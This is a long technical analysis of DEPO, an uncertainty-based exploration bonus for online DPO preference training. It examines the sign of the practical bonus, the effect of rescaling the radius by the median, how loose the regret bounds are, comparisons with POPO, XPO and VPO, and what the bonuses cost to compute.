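That term requires new responses from the policy throughout training, so Zhang and colleagues' objection to averages over the current policy's responses also applies to their own ideal objective. Past comparisons determine b, but as with COPO, the bonus can only apply to responses that the policy generates.

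The new responses don't need labels, as Chen and colleagues point out for POPO. The policy and the reference model provide Δ, and in DEPO the frozen features provide b. The obstacle is the time it takes to generate the responses during training.

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by reusing stored responses and weighting each by π/π_sam, the ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the sampler. This method, *importance sampling*, gives the right average in theory, but it performed very poorly. The weights can vary enormously. If the policy makes every token of a 200-token response 5 per cent more likely than the sampler does, the response's weight is about 17,000, and a few such responses can dominate the estimate.

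### The practical objective and its sign

Zhang and colleagues drop the new responses and apply the bonus to stored pairs. In the preprint, the policy maximises

−L_DPO(π) + α · Σ σ( +β log[ π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ] + b )

where the sum runs over all past comparisons and y′ is the sampler's response in each.

The plus sign before β does not follow from the ideal objective. Leaving the policy's response out of Δ = r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) gives −r̂(x, y′), so the bonus should be

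σ( −β log[ π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ] + b )

Without b, this is POPO's practical bonus. The preprint also says it follows the practice of VPO, XPO and POPO, which all make the sampled responses less likely. The plus sign is therefore probably a misprint.

If the code also has a plus sign, the bonus discourages exploration. Because σ(u) = 1 − σ(−u), the plus-sign version without b equals one minus POPO's bonus, so it is largest where POPO's bonus is smallest.

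The two policies with equal DPO loss in the earlier example, where nobody had judged response C, show the difference. With β = 0.1, b = 0 and the reference model as the sampler, the average bonuses are:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Minus sign | Plus sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| 0.074, 0.025, 0.901 | 0.559 | 0.441 |

The minus sign favours the policy that usually answers with C. The plus sign favours the policy that sticks to A and B.

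This holds beyond the example. If the reference model is the sampler, b = 0 and β ≤ 1, then the average bonus with a plus sign is at most 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only if the policy equals the reference model. The bonus would then reward the policy for not changing, like the faulty Hellinger bonus that Li and colleagues analysed.

The effect could be even worse if DEPO's code handles stored pairs the way POPO's does. Chen and colleagues use the preferred response in place of the policy's new one, which presumably leaves the rejected response as y′. With a plus sign, the bonus would then raise the probability of responses that annotators had rejected.

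The minus sign is the better choice for reimplementing DEPO because it follows from the ideal objective. The plus sign would raise the probability of y′, which would bring back some good responses that the policy had stopped producing after a few unlucky labels. But it would raise well-tested responses almost as strongly as untested ones, because b makes so little difference to the gradient.

The damage from using the wrong sign would depend on α. At the start of training, the DPO loss raises the log-probability of a preferred response with a weight of β/2, and the bonus changes the log-probability of y′ with a weight of about αβ/4. SE-POPO used α = 0.1 in its first round, which makes the bonus about 5 per cent as strong as the DPO loss.

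Zhang and colleagues set α to √T, where T is the number of rounds. If T is 3, α is about 1.73 and the bonus is 87 per cent as strong as the DPO loss. The bonus would then cancel most of the downward push on a rejected y′ with the plus sign, or most of the upward push on a preferred y′ with the minus sign.

If T instead counts individual comparisons, as in the algorithm, 20,000 comparisons would give α = 141 and a bonus about 70 times as strong as the DPO loss, so the labels would have little influence on training. The same value of α has a much stronger effect in the practical objective than in the ideal one because it multiplies a sum with one term per comparison instead of a single average.

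### What the radius does to the gradient

For a stored pair, b does not depend on the policy in training. The responses are fixed, the features come from a frozen model, and V depends only on past pairs. The policy therefore can't raise the bonus by changing b. With the minus sign, the gradient of the bonus for one pair is

−β · σ′( −r̂(x, y′) + b ) · ∇log π(y′|x)

It always lowers the probability of y′, and b only changes how strongly. Dropping the new samples also removed the part of the ideal gradient that rewarded unfamiliar responses.

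To see how much b can change the strength, let u = −r̂(x, y′). The derivative of log σ′(u) is 1 − 2σ(u), which always lies between −1 and 1. Adding b to u therefore changes log σ′ by at most b in either direction:

e⁻ᵇ ≤ σ′(u + b) / σ′(u) ≤ eᵇ

With b = 1, the weight could fall to 37 per cent of its original value or rise to 272 per cent, whereas with b = 0.02 it can change by only about 2 per cent. The same bound holds with the plus sign, where u is +r̂(x, y′).

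### Rescaling by the median radius

Zhang and colleagues find the theoretical confidence width cumbersome to compute, so they use

b = c_b · radius / (median radius + ε)

where c_b is 0.02 and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The median is over stored comparisons, so a typical pair has a b of about 0.02.

In the earlier example with two features, nine of the ten comparisons have a radius of 0.316 and the other has one of 0.707. The median is 0.316, so b is 0.02 for a pair along the first axis and about 0.045 for a pair along the second.

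The theoretical width would be far too large here. It is about 20 if the reward weights have a length of at most 1, the bound holds with 95 per cent probability and the unspecified constant in the formula is 1. b would then be 6.4 along the first axis, although the true reward gap for a unit difference can't exceed 1. Since σ(6.4) is 0.998, the bonus would be almost at its maximum for nearly every pair and would barely distinguish between them. Some rescaling is therefore necessary, but DEPO's rescaling makes b about 300 times smaller in this example.

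The next table lists how much b changes the strength of the downward push on y′, compared with the same bonus without b.

| Implicit reward of y′ | First axis, b = 0.02 | Second axis, b = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5% | +3.4% |
| 0 | −0.01% | −0.05% |
| −2 | −1.5% | −3.4% |

The radius makes almost no difference at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero. The larger effects appear only after the policy has changed a lot. With β = 0.03, DEPO's default, an implicit reward of −2 for a 200-token response means each token has become about 28 per cent less likely on average.

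Uncertainty can also weaken the bonus. Once the policy has made y′ less likely than the reference model does, a larger b reduces the bonus's further push away from y′. This fits the aim of not abandoning poorly tested responses too soon, but the bonus itself creates the push that a larger b reduces. With the plus sign, the bonus instead pushes the probability of y′ up, and the top and bottom rows of the table swap.

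The effect also depends on both responses in the pair, but the gradient acts only on y′. If y′ is ordinary and the policy's response y is unusual, the pair can have a large radius. The bonus then changes the gradient's effect on y′ but has no direct effect on y.

With c_b = 1, a typical pair would have b = 1, which could change the weight by up to a factor of 2.7. The gradient would still only lower the probability of y′, often less strongly for uncertain pairs, so a larger c_b would not turn the bonus into a reward for novelty.

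Rescaling by the median also removes one of the main advantages of the radius, that it shrinks as data accumulate. If the example had 900 comparisons along the first axis and 100 along the second, the radii would be 0.033 and 0.100, far smaller than before, but after rescaling b would be 0.02 and 0.06. The typical b stays the same however much data DEPO collects, so the bonus reflects only which pairs are less familiar than others. The optimism never fades by itself, so a developer who wants less of it later in training has to lower α or c_b.

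In large datasets, b can be well above 0.02 for unusual pairs, but its effect on the weight is still small. The squared radii of all stored pairs add up to at most the number of features. With 512 features and 20,000 comparisons, the average squared radius is at most 0.026, which corresponds to a radius of 0.16. If the median radius is also about 0.16, a pair with a radius close to 1 has a b of about 0.12, so the weight can change by only about 13 per cent.

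The effect could be even smaller when comparisons arrive in batches. The formula uses V from the previous round for the median but the updated V for the bonus. This makes little difference when each round adds one comparison. But if all ten comparisons in the example arrived in the first round, each would have a radius of 1 under the initial V, so the median would be 1. With the updated V, b would be only 0.006 along the first axis and 0.014 along the second.

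This analysis is based on the formulas in the preprint, and the code may work differently. With the minus sign and the same settings, DEPO's practical objective differs from POPO's only by a small change to the weights. A clear difference in performance between the two would therefore be surprising, unless the radius has a larger effect in the code.

### Using the radius to choose what to label

The radius could have a much greater effect if a program used it before labelling. The policy could write several responses to each prompt, and the program could calculate the radius of every pair and send the pair with the largest radius to an annotator. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe online training as adaptively collecting new preference data, and this design would use uncertainty directly to choose which data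 to collect.

In the two-feature example, the program would pick a pair that differs along the second axis over a pair that differs by the same amount along the first. In DEPO's practical loss, the same difference in radius would change a few gradient weights by a few per cent at most. c_b and the median also don't affect selection, because multiplying all radii by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

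Asghari and colleagues select pairs from 16 responses in this way, using an ensemble. The radius could replace the ensemble's disagreement, so there would be no reward models to train. The policy would have to generate all 16 responses, and the program would need features for all of them instead of for two.

Picking the largest radius could pair a sensible answer with nonsense, and such a lopsided comparison would teach the policy little. A better rule might compare each candidate with the same sampler response and pick the one with the highest σ(Δ + b), the quantity inside DEPO's ideal bonus. The estimated reward can then rule out poor candidates:

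| Candidate | Δ | b | σ(Δ + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, slightly better | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Unfamiliar, equally good | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Nonsense | −3 | 1 | 0.12 |

This rule picks the unfamiliar response and avoids the nonsense, as long as the nonsense has a low estimated reward. Unlike selection by radius alone, the rule depends on the scale of b. If all three values of b were 50 times smaller, it would pick the familiar response.

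Selection can only choose among responses that the policy writes. If good responses are extremely rare, as in the two-armed bandit example, even 16 attempts will usually produce none. The ideal objective has the same problem at first, but once the policy has produced an unfamiliar response, training on that objective can make similar ones more common. A method could combine the two by using σ(Δ + b) both to choose pairs for labelling and as a reward for new responses, but this would require the extra generation that DEPO's practical version avoids.

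## What the regret guarantees establish

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on DEPO's *regret*, the total shortfall of the policies used during training relative to the best policy. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round stays the same, whereas if it grows in proportion to √T, the average shortfall halves each time T quadruples.

DEPO, like POPO, measures regret as a shortfall in win probability. In each round, the regret is the best policy's chance of beating the sampler's response to the prompt, minus the chance that DEPO's policy beats it. This *preference regret* can't exceed 1 per round, so the total over T rounds is trivially at most T.

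### DEPO's assumptions and bounds

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a reward of the form θᵀφ(x, y) with known features. The weights θ have length at most S and every feature difference ψ has length at most 1, so no reward gap exceeds S. The true reward must also belong to a finite set of candidates, R.

Linearity is the most demanding of these assumptions, because it requires the frozen, projected hidden states to contain everything raters care about, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Finiteness matters less, because the bound contains only the logarithm of the number of candidates. If each of 512 weights could take 1,000 values, there would be 10¹⁵³⁶ candidates, but the logarithm would be about 3,500.

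Under the first two assumptions, a confidence lemma limits the error of the estimated reward gaps. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every pair in every round,

| true gap − estimated gap | ≤ w · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

where the confidence width is

w = (c/κ) · ( √λ · S + √( log(det V / det λI) + 2 log(1/δ) ) )

Here c is an unspecified constant, and κ is the slope of the sigmoid at S, which is its smallest slope over the permitted reward gaps. The uncertainty b is the width times the radius.

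The theorem gives two regret bounds, which leave out logarithmic factors:

- In general: √T · log|R| + e^O(S) · d · √T
- On "γ-diverse" tasks: √T · log|R| + e^O(S) · √d · ( √(T/γ) + 1/γ² )

The factor e^O(S) grows exponentially with S. A task is γ-diverse if new pairs vary enough in every direction, meaning that in every round the expected value of (uᵀψ)² is at least γ for any unit vector u. Zhang and colleagues present the second bound as evidence that DEPO adapts to the difficulty of the task and can do better than the worst case.

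### The proof in three steps

Let W(π) be the true probability that policy π beats the sampler in a given round, and let G(π) be the optimistic estimate, the average of σ(estimated gap + b). If π* is the best policy and π is DEPO's, the shortfall is

W(π*) − W(π) = [ W(π*) − G(π*) ] + [ G(π*) − G(π) ] + [ G(π) − W(π) ]

The proof limits each bracket in turn:

1. By the confidence lemma, the estimated gap plus b is at least the true gap. The optimistic estimate for π* is therefore never too low, and the first bracket is at most zero.
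2. DEPO chose π because it had the highest sum of fit to the labels and α · G. So G(π*) can exceed G(π) only if π fits the labels better than π* does. With high probability, no candidate reward fits them much better than the true one, which limits the second bracket to (2/α) · log(|R|T/δ).
3. The estimated gap can exceed the true gap by b, and G adds another b. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so the third bracket is at most b/2.

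Over the whole run, the third step contributes half the sum of all the b values. This sum grows slowly because each comparison shrinks the radius in its own direction. With one feature and λ = 1, repeated comparisons with ψ = 1 have radii of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and the first 100 add up to only 18.6. With d features, the sum of the radii is at most

√( 2dT · log(1 + T/(λd)) )

The width contributes another factor of about √d, which gives the d√T in the general bound.

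### Why diversity can't improve the rate

The second bound looks better if γ is large, but γ can't be large. The expected squared length of ψ is at most 1. It is also the sum of the expected squared differences along the d feature axes, each of which is at least γ. So dγ ≤ 1, and γ is at most 1/d. It follows that

√(dT/γ) ≥ √(d²T) = d√T

The data-dependent rate is therefore better than the worst-case rate by at most logarithmic factors. With d = 512, λ = 1 and T = 60,000, the general argument bounds the sum of the radii by about 17,100. With γ at its maximum of 1/512, the diversity argument gives a bound of about 15,700, plus a term for the early rounds.

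That term cancels the small gain. It covers a *burn-in* period before the matrix has reliably grown in every direction, and its length is proportional to 1/γ². With 512 features, 1/γ² is at least 262,144, so the burn-in is longer than 262,144 comparisons, up to constants and a logarithm. The last step of the proof uses 1/γ, but the lemma it relies on gives 1/γ². A sharper inequality could probably justify 1/γ, but with typical constants the burn-in would still be about 83,000 comparisons.

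The diversity condition also assumes that much of the exploration problem is already solved. It must hold for every policy that DEPO might reach, so ordinary sampling must already produce informative pairs in every direction. In the two-armed bandit that Xie and colleagues use to show how passive exploration fails, the two draws differ in only about 0.2 per cent of early rounds when ε = 0.001. If the arms differ by 1 on a single feature, γ is at most about 0.002, so 1/γ² is at least about 250,000. The condition becomes harder to meet as training succeeds. A policy that settles on one answer per prompt produces identical pairs under DEPO's default sampler, so γ falls to zero.

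A useful data-dependent bound would show that exploration is easier when the features have little variety, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe tasks with more variety as easier. The width depends on det V, which grows more slowly when the comparisons lie in only a few directions, and the sum of the radii has a similar limit. If all 60,000 comparisons varied along 20 directions, the part of the bound that comes from b would be about twelve times smaller than in the general case. The proof loses this advantage by replacing det V with its largest possible value.

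### The theoretical width in numbers

Suppose S = 5, so the best response can beat the worst about 99.3 per cent of the time. With 512 features, 60,000 comparisons, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, the largest width under the theorem is

w ≈ 150 × (5 + 49.5) ≈ 8,200

The factor of 150 is 1/κ, which results from assuming that every label might come from a very lopsided comparison. The 49.5 comes almost entirely from the number of features.

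If the comparisons cover all directions evenly, a new pair with a ψ of length 1 has a radius of about 0.092, so b is about 750, while the true reward gap can't exceed 5. With 750 added inside it, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 in double precision, so the bonus would have no effect on training. A smaller reward range helps but isn't enough, since b would still be about 24 with S = 1.

In practice, DEPO typically uses b = 0.02, which is nearly 40,000 times smaller than 750. At that value, b no longer gives a valid confidence bound, so the theorem doesn't apply.

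The regret bound is similarly loose. At 60,000 comparisons, the third step of the proof allows a total regret of about 70 million, although the total can't exceed 60,000. That part of the bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after more than 1.5 trillion comparisons. The bound therefore provides no numerical assurance about a training run of realistic size. Worst-case bounds are often loose, but their growth rates can still usefully guide design.

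### Where the proof and the algorithm part

A more serious problem is that the proof is for a different objective from DEPO's. In the proof, G uses a reward estimate from a separate logistic regression on the past labels, and this estimate does not depend on the policy. In DEPO's objective, the estimated gap is Δ, the difference in the policy's own implicit rewards, which changes as the policy trains.

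Zhang and colleagues set the regression estimate equal to the implicit reward of the trained policy. But the two generally differ, because the regression fits only the labels, while DEPO's policy also maximises a bonus. The confidence lemma bounds the error of the regression estimate but not the error of the policy's implicit reward.

The mismatch also appears in the treatment of α. In the proof, a larger α shrinks the second bracket and has no drawback elsewhere, so the best choice would be an infinite α. This makes sense if G contains a fixed estimate that already reflects the labels. In DEPO, however, the DPO loss is the only part of the objective that uses the labels' outcomes, and with an infinite α it would have no influence on the policy. The value α = √T therefore doesn't come from balancing exploration against fit.

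One could try to repair the proof by using the policy's own Δ throughout. The proof defines π* as the best policy under the KL penalty, so its implicit reward gaps equal the true gaps. Its estimated win rate is then exact with b = 0, and the first bracket is zero. The radius is no longer necessary for optimism, and a positive b only adds to the overestimation in the third step. The radius might still help when the best policy's responses are more uncertain than the current policy's, but the proof does not account for this.

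This repaired version with b = 0 is essentially the proof that Chen and colleagues give for POPO. Their proof uses the labels to control the third bracket. A policy that mispredicts past win rates fits the labels worse, so the larger its errors, the less likely the maximisation is to select it. The proof also uses a coverage matrix to help extend accuracy on past comparisons to new ones, but the algorithm never has to compute that matrix. So there is no theoretical reason yet to expect DEPO's radius to improve on POPO.

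The proof also covers only the ideal objective, which uses new responses from the policy. Chen and colleagues bound the effect of dropping those responses for POPO, but Zhang and colleagues give no equivalent result for DEPO's practical loss.

### Bounds for the other methods

The other guarantees differ in what they measure, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

| | Quantity with a bound | Growth, without logarithms | Dependence on the reward range |
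|---|---|---|---|
| DEPO | Total preference regret | d√T | Exponential |
| COPO | Total regret in regularised reward | d√T | Exponential |
| XPO | Shortfall of the chosen policy | √(C/T) | Exponential |
| POPO | Total preference regret against a fixed sampler | √(dT), plus a term in βT | None |
| SE-POPO | Comparisons needed for a shortfall below ε | d/ε² | Seventh power |

Bai and colleagues assume a linear reward and prove COPO's bound for the norm of the policy's average feature vector. The usual argument that radii add up slowly works only if the vectors being measured are the same ones added to the matrix. COPO builds its matrix from differences between responses but applies the norm to single responses. In the earlier example, repeated comparisons of A with B never brought A's norm below 0.707, so over T rounds the norms add up to at least 0.707T, which grows faster than √T. The argument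 needs an extra step, such as measuring every response relative to a fixed baseline that also appears in the comparisons.

XPO's bound assumes that the policy class contains the best policy under the KL penalty and that no policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's by more than a set factor. It doesn't need linear features. The number C in the table is the *coverability*, which measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover every policy in the class. In the two-armed bandit, a distribution that picks each arm half the time covers every policy with a ratio of at most 2. C is therefore at most 2 however rarely the reference model picks the good arm, which is an improvement over passive exploration.

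XPO's bound on the shortfall contains the factor e^(2R_max), where R_max is the reward range, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with e^(4R_max). Xie and colleagues considered exponential dependence on the range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model, but SE-POPO's guarantee shows that it can be avoided, with a factor of R_max⁷ instead. At a range of 5, e^(4R_max) is about 490 million and R_max⁷ is about 78,000. At a range of 10, they are about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 10 million.

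SE-POPO's result also has demanding conditions. Chen and colleagues assume that the win probability is a weighted sum of features, while the other linear analyses assume this about the reward. This avoids the flat ends of the sigmoid but may require many more features. For example, ten separate responses have ten rewards but form 45 pairs, each with its own win probability. An extension replaces the linear assumption with a more general measure of complexity.

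Their theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, which is 0.004 at 60,000 comparisons. DEPO's default β is 0.03. At that value, if the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model is 71, as in the earlier 200-token example, the extra term in POPO's bound allows a shortfall of 0.53 in win probability per round, however long training runs.

DEPO reintroduces the exponential factor that POPO was designed to remove. It bounds preference regret, but the confidence width contains 1/κ, which is 150 at S = 5 and about 22,000 at S = 10. The factor appears because DEPO estimates reward gaps with a plain coverage matrix and only then converts them to win probabilities.

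A bonus may also be unnecessary. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that online preference training without a bonus can keep total regret below a fixed constant, however many rounds it runs. The proof requires the candidate rewards to be bounded, so the trained policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce. But that probability can differ from the reference model's by a factor exponential in the reward bound. A good response that starts out rare may therefore stay rare for many rounds, and the constant limit on regret can be very large.

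### Comparisons that leave the important gap unknown

Li and Yan argue that optimistic methods can favor the right uncertain responses but choose the wrong responses to compare them with. Their first example is VPO, which measures optimism relative to a fixed calibration distribution but draws both responses from the current policy.

Suppose C has a reward of 1, A and B have a reward of 0, and the reference model gives all three equal probability. The calibration distribution gives more than half its probability to C. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't include C, so its label gives no information about how C compares with A or B. VPO then assumes the most favourable case, in which the better of A and B has a much higher reward than C, and the next policy almost never produces C. Nearly every new pair contains only A and B, and further labels on these two can't correct the mistake.

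Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16 per cent, VPO's policy stays at least ½ below the best achievable value for up to ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest reward VPO allows. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The exponential factor in VPO's regret bound therefore reflects a real weakness of the algorithm.

Drawing the second response from the calibration distribution can also fail if that distribution is fixed and poor. In another example, the three responses have rewards of 0, 10 and 8, and the reference model almost always writes the worst one. The policy's response wins nearly every comparison, so the labels don't show which of the two good responses is better. If the reference model writes each good response once in 10,000 draws, the failure can last 10,000 rounds. This bound is weaker than the first, since it guarantees a shortfall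 of only 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64. Like SE-POPO's design, it supports improving the opponent in each comparison along with the policy.

Li and Yan propose a scheme in which each new policy is optimistic relative to the previous one. The next comparison takes one response from each of the two policies, so the label measures the same kind of reward gap that the optimism inflated. They prove a regret bound that grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T for small β and reaches T^(2/3) at β = 1. The bound's other factors grow only polynomially with the reward range and the number of possible responses. They conjecture that avoiding exponential factors requires regret to grow faster than √T in this way.

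The guarantee covers only a bandit without prompts, and the bound includes the square of the number of possible responses. The result supports the sampling rule, but a language model has so many possible responses that the bound gives no usable estimate of how many labels the rule would need.

DEPO's ideal objective already follows half of this rule, because b measures uncertainty about the gap between the policy's response and the sampler's. If annotators have compared only A with B, the bonus favours C. But by default, DEPO then draws both responses from the updated policy. If that policy almost always writes C, the next pair is usually C against itself, and the label provides no information. Keeping the previous policy as the sampler for one more round would compare C with A or B instead. This small change to the algorithm would help only if the training objective gave the radius enough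 influence for the policy to start producing C.

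## What the bonuses cost to compute

DEPO's practical objective omits the ideal objective's reward for unfamiliar responses, because generating new responses during training takes a lot of time. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting method lightweight, but they report no running times, memory use or hardware. Operation counts support the description, since with an 8-billion-parameter model, calculating the radius takes less than a millionth of the work of training on one comparison.

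### The radius compared with a forward pass

A *forward pass*, which runs a language model over a text, takes roughly two operations (one multiplication and one addition) per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a forward pass over two 500-token responses therefore takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. Training on the same two responses takes about three times as many, because it adds a gradient calculation that takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

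| Step for one comparison, with d = 512 | Operations | Does plain online DPO need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating both responses | 1.6 × 10¹³, one token after another | Yes |
| Labelling with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 1.6 × 10¹³ | Yes, unless people label |
| Running the reference model on both responses | 1.6 × 10¹³ | Yes |
| Training the policy on both responses | 4.8 × 10¹³ | Yes |
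| Averaging the hidden states | 4 million | No |
| Projecting the difference to 512 numbers | 0.07 million | No |
| Updating V⁻¹ | 1 million | No |
| Calculating one radius | 0.5 million | No |

The projection figure assumes that one in 64 entries of the random matrix is nonzero, a common choice for vectors of 4,096 numbers. A dense matrix would need about 4 million operations, which is still very little computation.

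DPO already runs the reference model on both responses to get their probabilities, and a program can save the hidden states in the same pass. This avoids a separate pass for feature extraction, which would be the only step to take much compute. The program should average the hidden states immediately, because those of all tokens take about 8 MB per comparison in 16-bit precision, or 160 GB for 20,000 comparisons. The projected differences for the same data take only 82 MB in double precision. Once the program has saved these and the reference probabilities, it can remove the reference model from memory and free about 16 GB.

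This works because DEPO keeps the same reference model in every round. SELM replaces its reference model each round. V needs features from a fixed model, so adding a radius to SELM would require an extra forward pass.

Tuyls and colleagues estimated that each RepExp training step on the MATH benchmark took about 1.37 times as long as with plain GRPO. They attribute the whole difference to running the frozen model on the sampled responses, which nothing else in their setup required because they trained without a KL penalty. They point out that the overhead would disappear with a KL penalty, since computing it already requires running that model. DPO would also avoid the overhead because its loss always uses the reference model.

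The practical bonus doesn't add any passes through the policy either. It uses the probability of the sampler's response, which is already computed for the DPO loss.

Operation counts can understate how long small calculations take, especially since GPUs are slower in double precision than in the 16-bit arithmetic of language models. But even if each operation on V⁻¹ took a hundred times as long as one in the forward pass, one update and one radius would take about 1/100,000 of the time of the forward pass.

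### Keeping V⁻¹ up to date

Inverting a 512 × 512 coverage matrix from scratch takes about d³, or 134 million, operations. When one comparison arrives at a time, DEPO avoids this with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which calculates the new inverse from the old one. With u = V⁻¹ψ, it is

(V + ψψᵀ)⁻¹ = V⁻¹ − uuᵀ / (1 + ψᵀu)

Calculating u takes 2d² operations and subtracting the scaled outer product takes another 2d², for a total of about 1 million. In the earlier two-feature example, V⁻¹ had diagonal entries 0.1 and 0.5 after ten comparisons. An eleventh comparison along the second axis gives u = (0, 0.5) and a denominator of 1.5. The formula subtracts 0.25/1.5 = 0.167 from the second diagonal entry, leaving 1/3. This is the correct inverse, since the second diagonal entry of V has risen from 2 to 3.

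DEPO also recalculates the radius of every past pair after each update. The vector u makes this cheaper too. For a past pair with feature difference ψₛ,

new radius² = old radius² − (ψₛᵀu)² / (1 + ψᵀu)

This takes about 1,000 operations per pair instead of half a million. The shortcut hardly matters with large batches. A run with three rounds of 20,000 comparisons requires 120,000 radii, which take about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations to calculate without the shortcut. That is less than half a per cent of the operations in a forward pass over a single pair.

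For large batches, inverting V once is faster than updating its inverse after each comparison. With n new comparisons, Sherman–Morrison updates take 4nd² operations, while adding n outer products to V and inverting once takes 2nd² + d³, which is fewer once n exceeds d/2, or 256. With 20,000 comparisons, the single inversion method takes 11 billion operations instead of 21 billion. It saves even more time on a GPU, which can add all the outer products in one matrix multiplication but has to run the updates one after another. For small batches, the Woodbury identity, which generalises Sherman–Morrison, adds k comparisons at once by inverting a k × k matrix. This suits algorithms that retrain after every 64 labels.

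Instead of inverting V, a program can factor it as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal, in about 45 million operations. The radius of a pair is then the length of the vector z that solves Lz = ψ. Solving for z takes half as many operations as multiplying ψ by V⁻¹ and is less sensitive to rounding.

Rounding is a problem in these calculations. Zhang and colleagues and Tuyls and colleagues both use double precision, which the latter found necessary in one experiment. If λ = 0.01, an untested direction has an entry of 100 in V⁻¹. After a comparison with a feature difference of length 100 in that direction, the entry should be about 0.0001, which the formula calculates as 100 − 99.9999. Single precision stores numbers near 100 in steps of about 0.000008, so the result can be several per cent off after one update. In double precision the error is less than a billionth of the entry. Storing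 V alongside its inverse takes another 2 MiB and lets a program recompute the inverse from V if errors build up.

### How the cost grows with the number of features

Memory and update time grow with d², and the time for a fresh inversion grows with d³.

| Features | Size of V⁻¹ in double precision | Operations for one update | Operations for a fresh inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, as in DEPO | 2 MiB | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
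| 4,096, the full hidden state of Llama-3-8B | 128 MiB | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 12,288, the full hidden state of GPT-3 | 1.1 GiB | 6.0 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| 8 billion, one per parameter | 500 million terabytes | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁹ |

DEPO could therefore skip the random projection without adding much computation. With all 4,096 features, computing the 120,000 radii in the three-round run would take about 4 × 10¹² operations, a quarter of one forward pass. Using all the features would avoid the projection's tendency to understate novelty once the data cover many directions. It might not improve training, since covering more features takes more comparisons.

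The last row of the table uses a response's raw gradient as its feature vector, meaning the derivative of its log-probability with respect to every parameter. The resulting matrix would be too large for any computer to store, though these features have some theoretical appeal because the implicit reward is linear in them for small weight changes.

An equivalent formula for the radius needs only the inner products between comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, these form a 20,000 × 20,000 matrix that takes up 3.2 GB, however many features there are. But calculating the inner products with a new pair requires the gradients of all the old pairs, which would take up 320 TB at 16 GB each. Projecting each gradient to a few hundred numbers solves the storage problem, but every response would still need its own backward pass, which hidden states don't require.

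### What generating new responses costs

Writing a response takes about as many operations as scoring it, but usually much more time. The reason, according to the full cost model in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), is that the number of sequential steps in generation grows in proportion to response length, because each token depends on the ones before it. But a model can score all the tokens of a finished response at once.

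A GPU that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and reads 2 terabytes of memory per second can score two 500-token responses in 0.08 seconds. Writing them side by side takes 4 seconds, because the GPU has to read the model's 16 GB of weights 500 times. Writing 50 pairs at once would ideally still take about 4 seconds, about as long as scoring them, since each reading of the weights serves every response. In practice, writing remains slower because the GPU also has to read each response's stored data about earlier tokens, and a few very long responses can hold up a whole batch.

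Generation takes about two thirds of training time, according to several recent measurements. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports more than 68.4 per cent for reinforcement learning from human feedback with separate reward and critic models, and *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65 per cent across four reinforcement learning algorithms. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70 per cent of computing resources when responses are up to 16,000 tokens long.

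The share of time spent on generation varies a lot within a single project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, generation took 37 per cent of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 23 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. In the second, the models produced long chains of reasoning, and the shares rose to 80.8 and 86.6 per cent. The larger model's responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, and some reached the limit of 16,384.

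None of these figures comes from iterative DPO. Chat responses of around 500 tokens are closer to the low end of the range, and DPO can generate a large batch at the start of each round instead of pausing at every update. The figures still allow a rough estimate of what DEPO's ideal objective would add. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in each of three rounds takes 120,000 responses. Because DEPO trains on all comparisons so far, it goes through 20,000 pairs in the first round, 40,000 in the second and 60,000 in the third. Generating one new response for each pair would take another 120,000, doubling the total. The run would become 37 per cent longer if generation originally took 37 per cent of it, and 81 per cent longer if generation took 80.8 per cent.

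Training on the new responses would take more time, and so would copying the latest weights to the software that generates them. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, this kind of preparation took 15 per cent of the time for the smaller model.

Chen and colleagues found sampling new responses "extremely slow" when they implemented POPO, and dropped the part of the bonus that needed it. They blamed their limited computing resources and a lack of efficient software for generating text during training. Software has improved since then. Lanchantin and colleagues ran fully online DPO, and RepExp's training samples eight new responses per prompt. The ideal objective therefore takes a lot of compute but is now feasible.

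A program might also save compute by refreshing the responses for the ideal bonus only every few updates and correcting for their age with importance sampling. The online DPO in *Humanline* (2025) similarly doesn't sample at every step, because sampling that often is slower, costs more and gives worse results. Importance sampling performed very poorly for Chen and colleagues, but the weights would be much less extreme if the responses were only a few updates old. If the policy has made each token of a 200-token response 0.1 per cent more likely, the weight is 1.2, compared with about 17,000 for a change of 5 per cent. Nobody seems to have tested this approach with DEPO or POPO.

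However, the practical versions of DEPO's main rivals, XPO, VPO, SELM and POPO, also reuse stored responses. Reuse saves computation relative to DEPO's own ideal objective, but DEPO still does slightly more computation than these methods.

### Counting networks and ensembles

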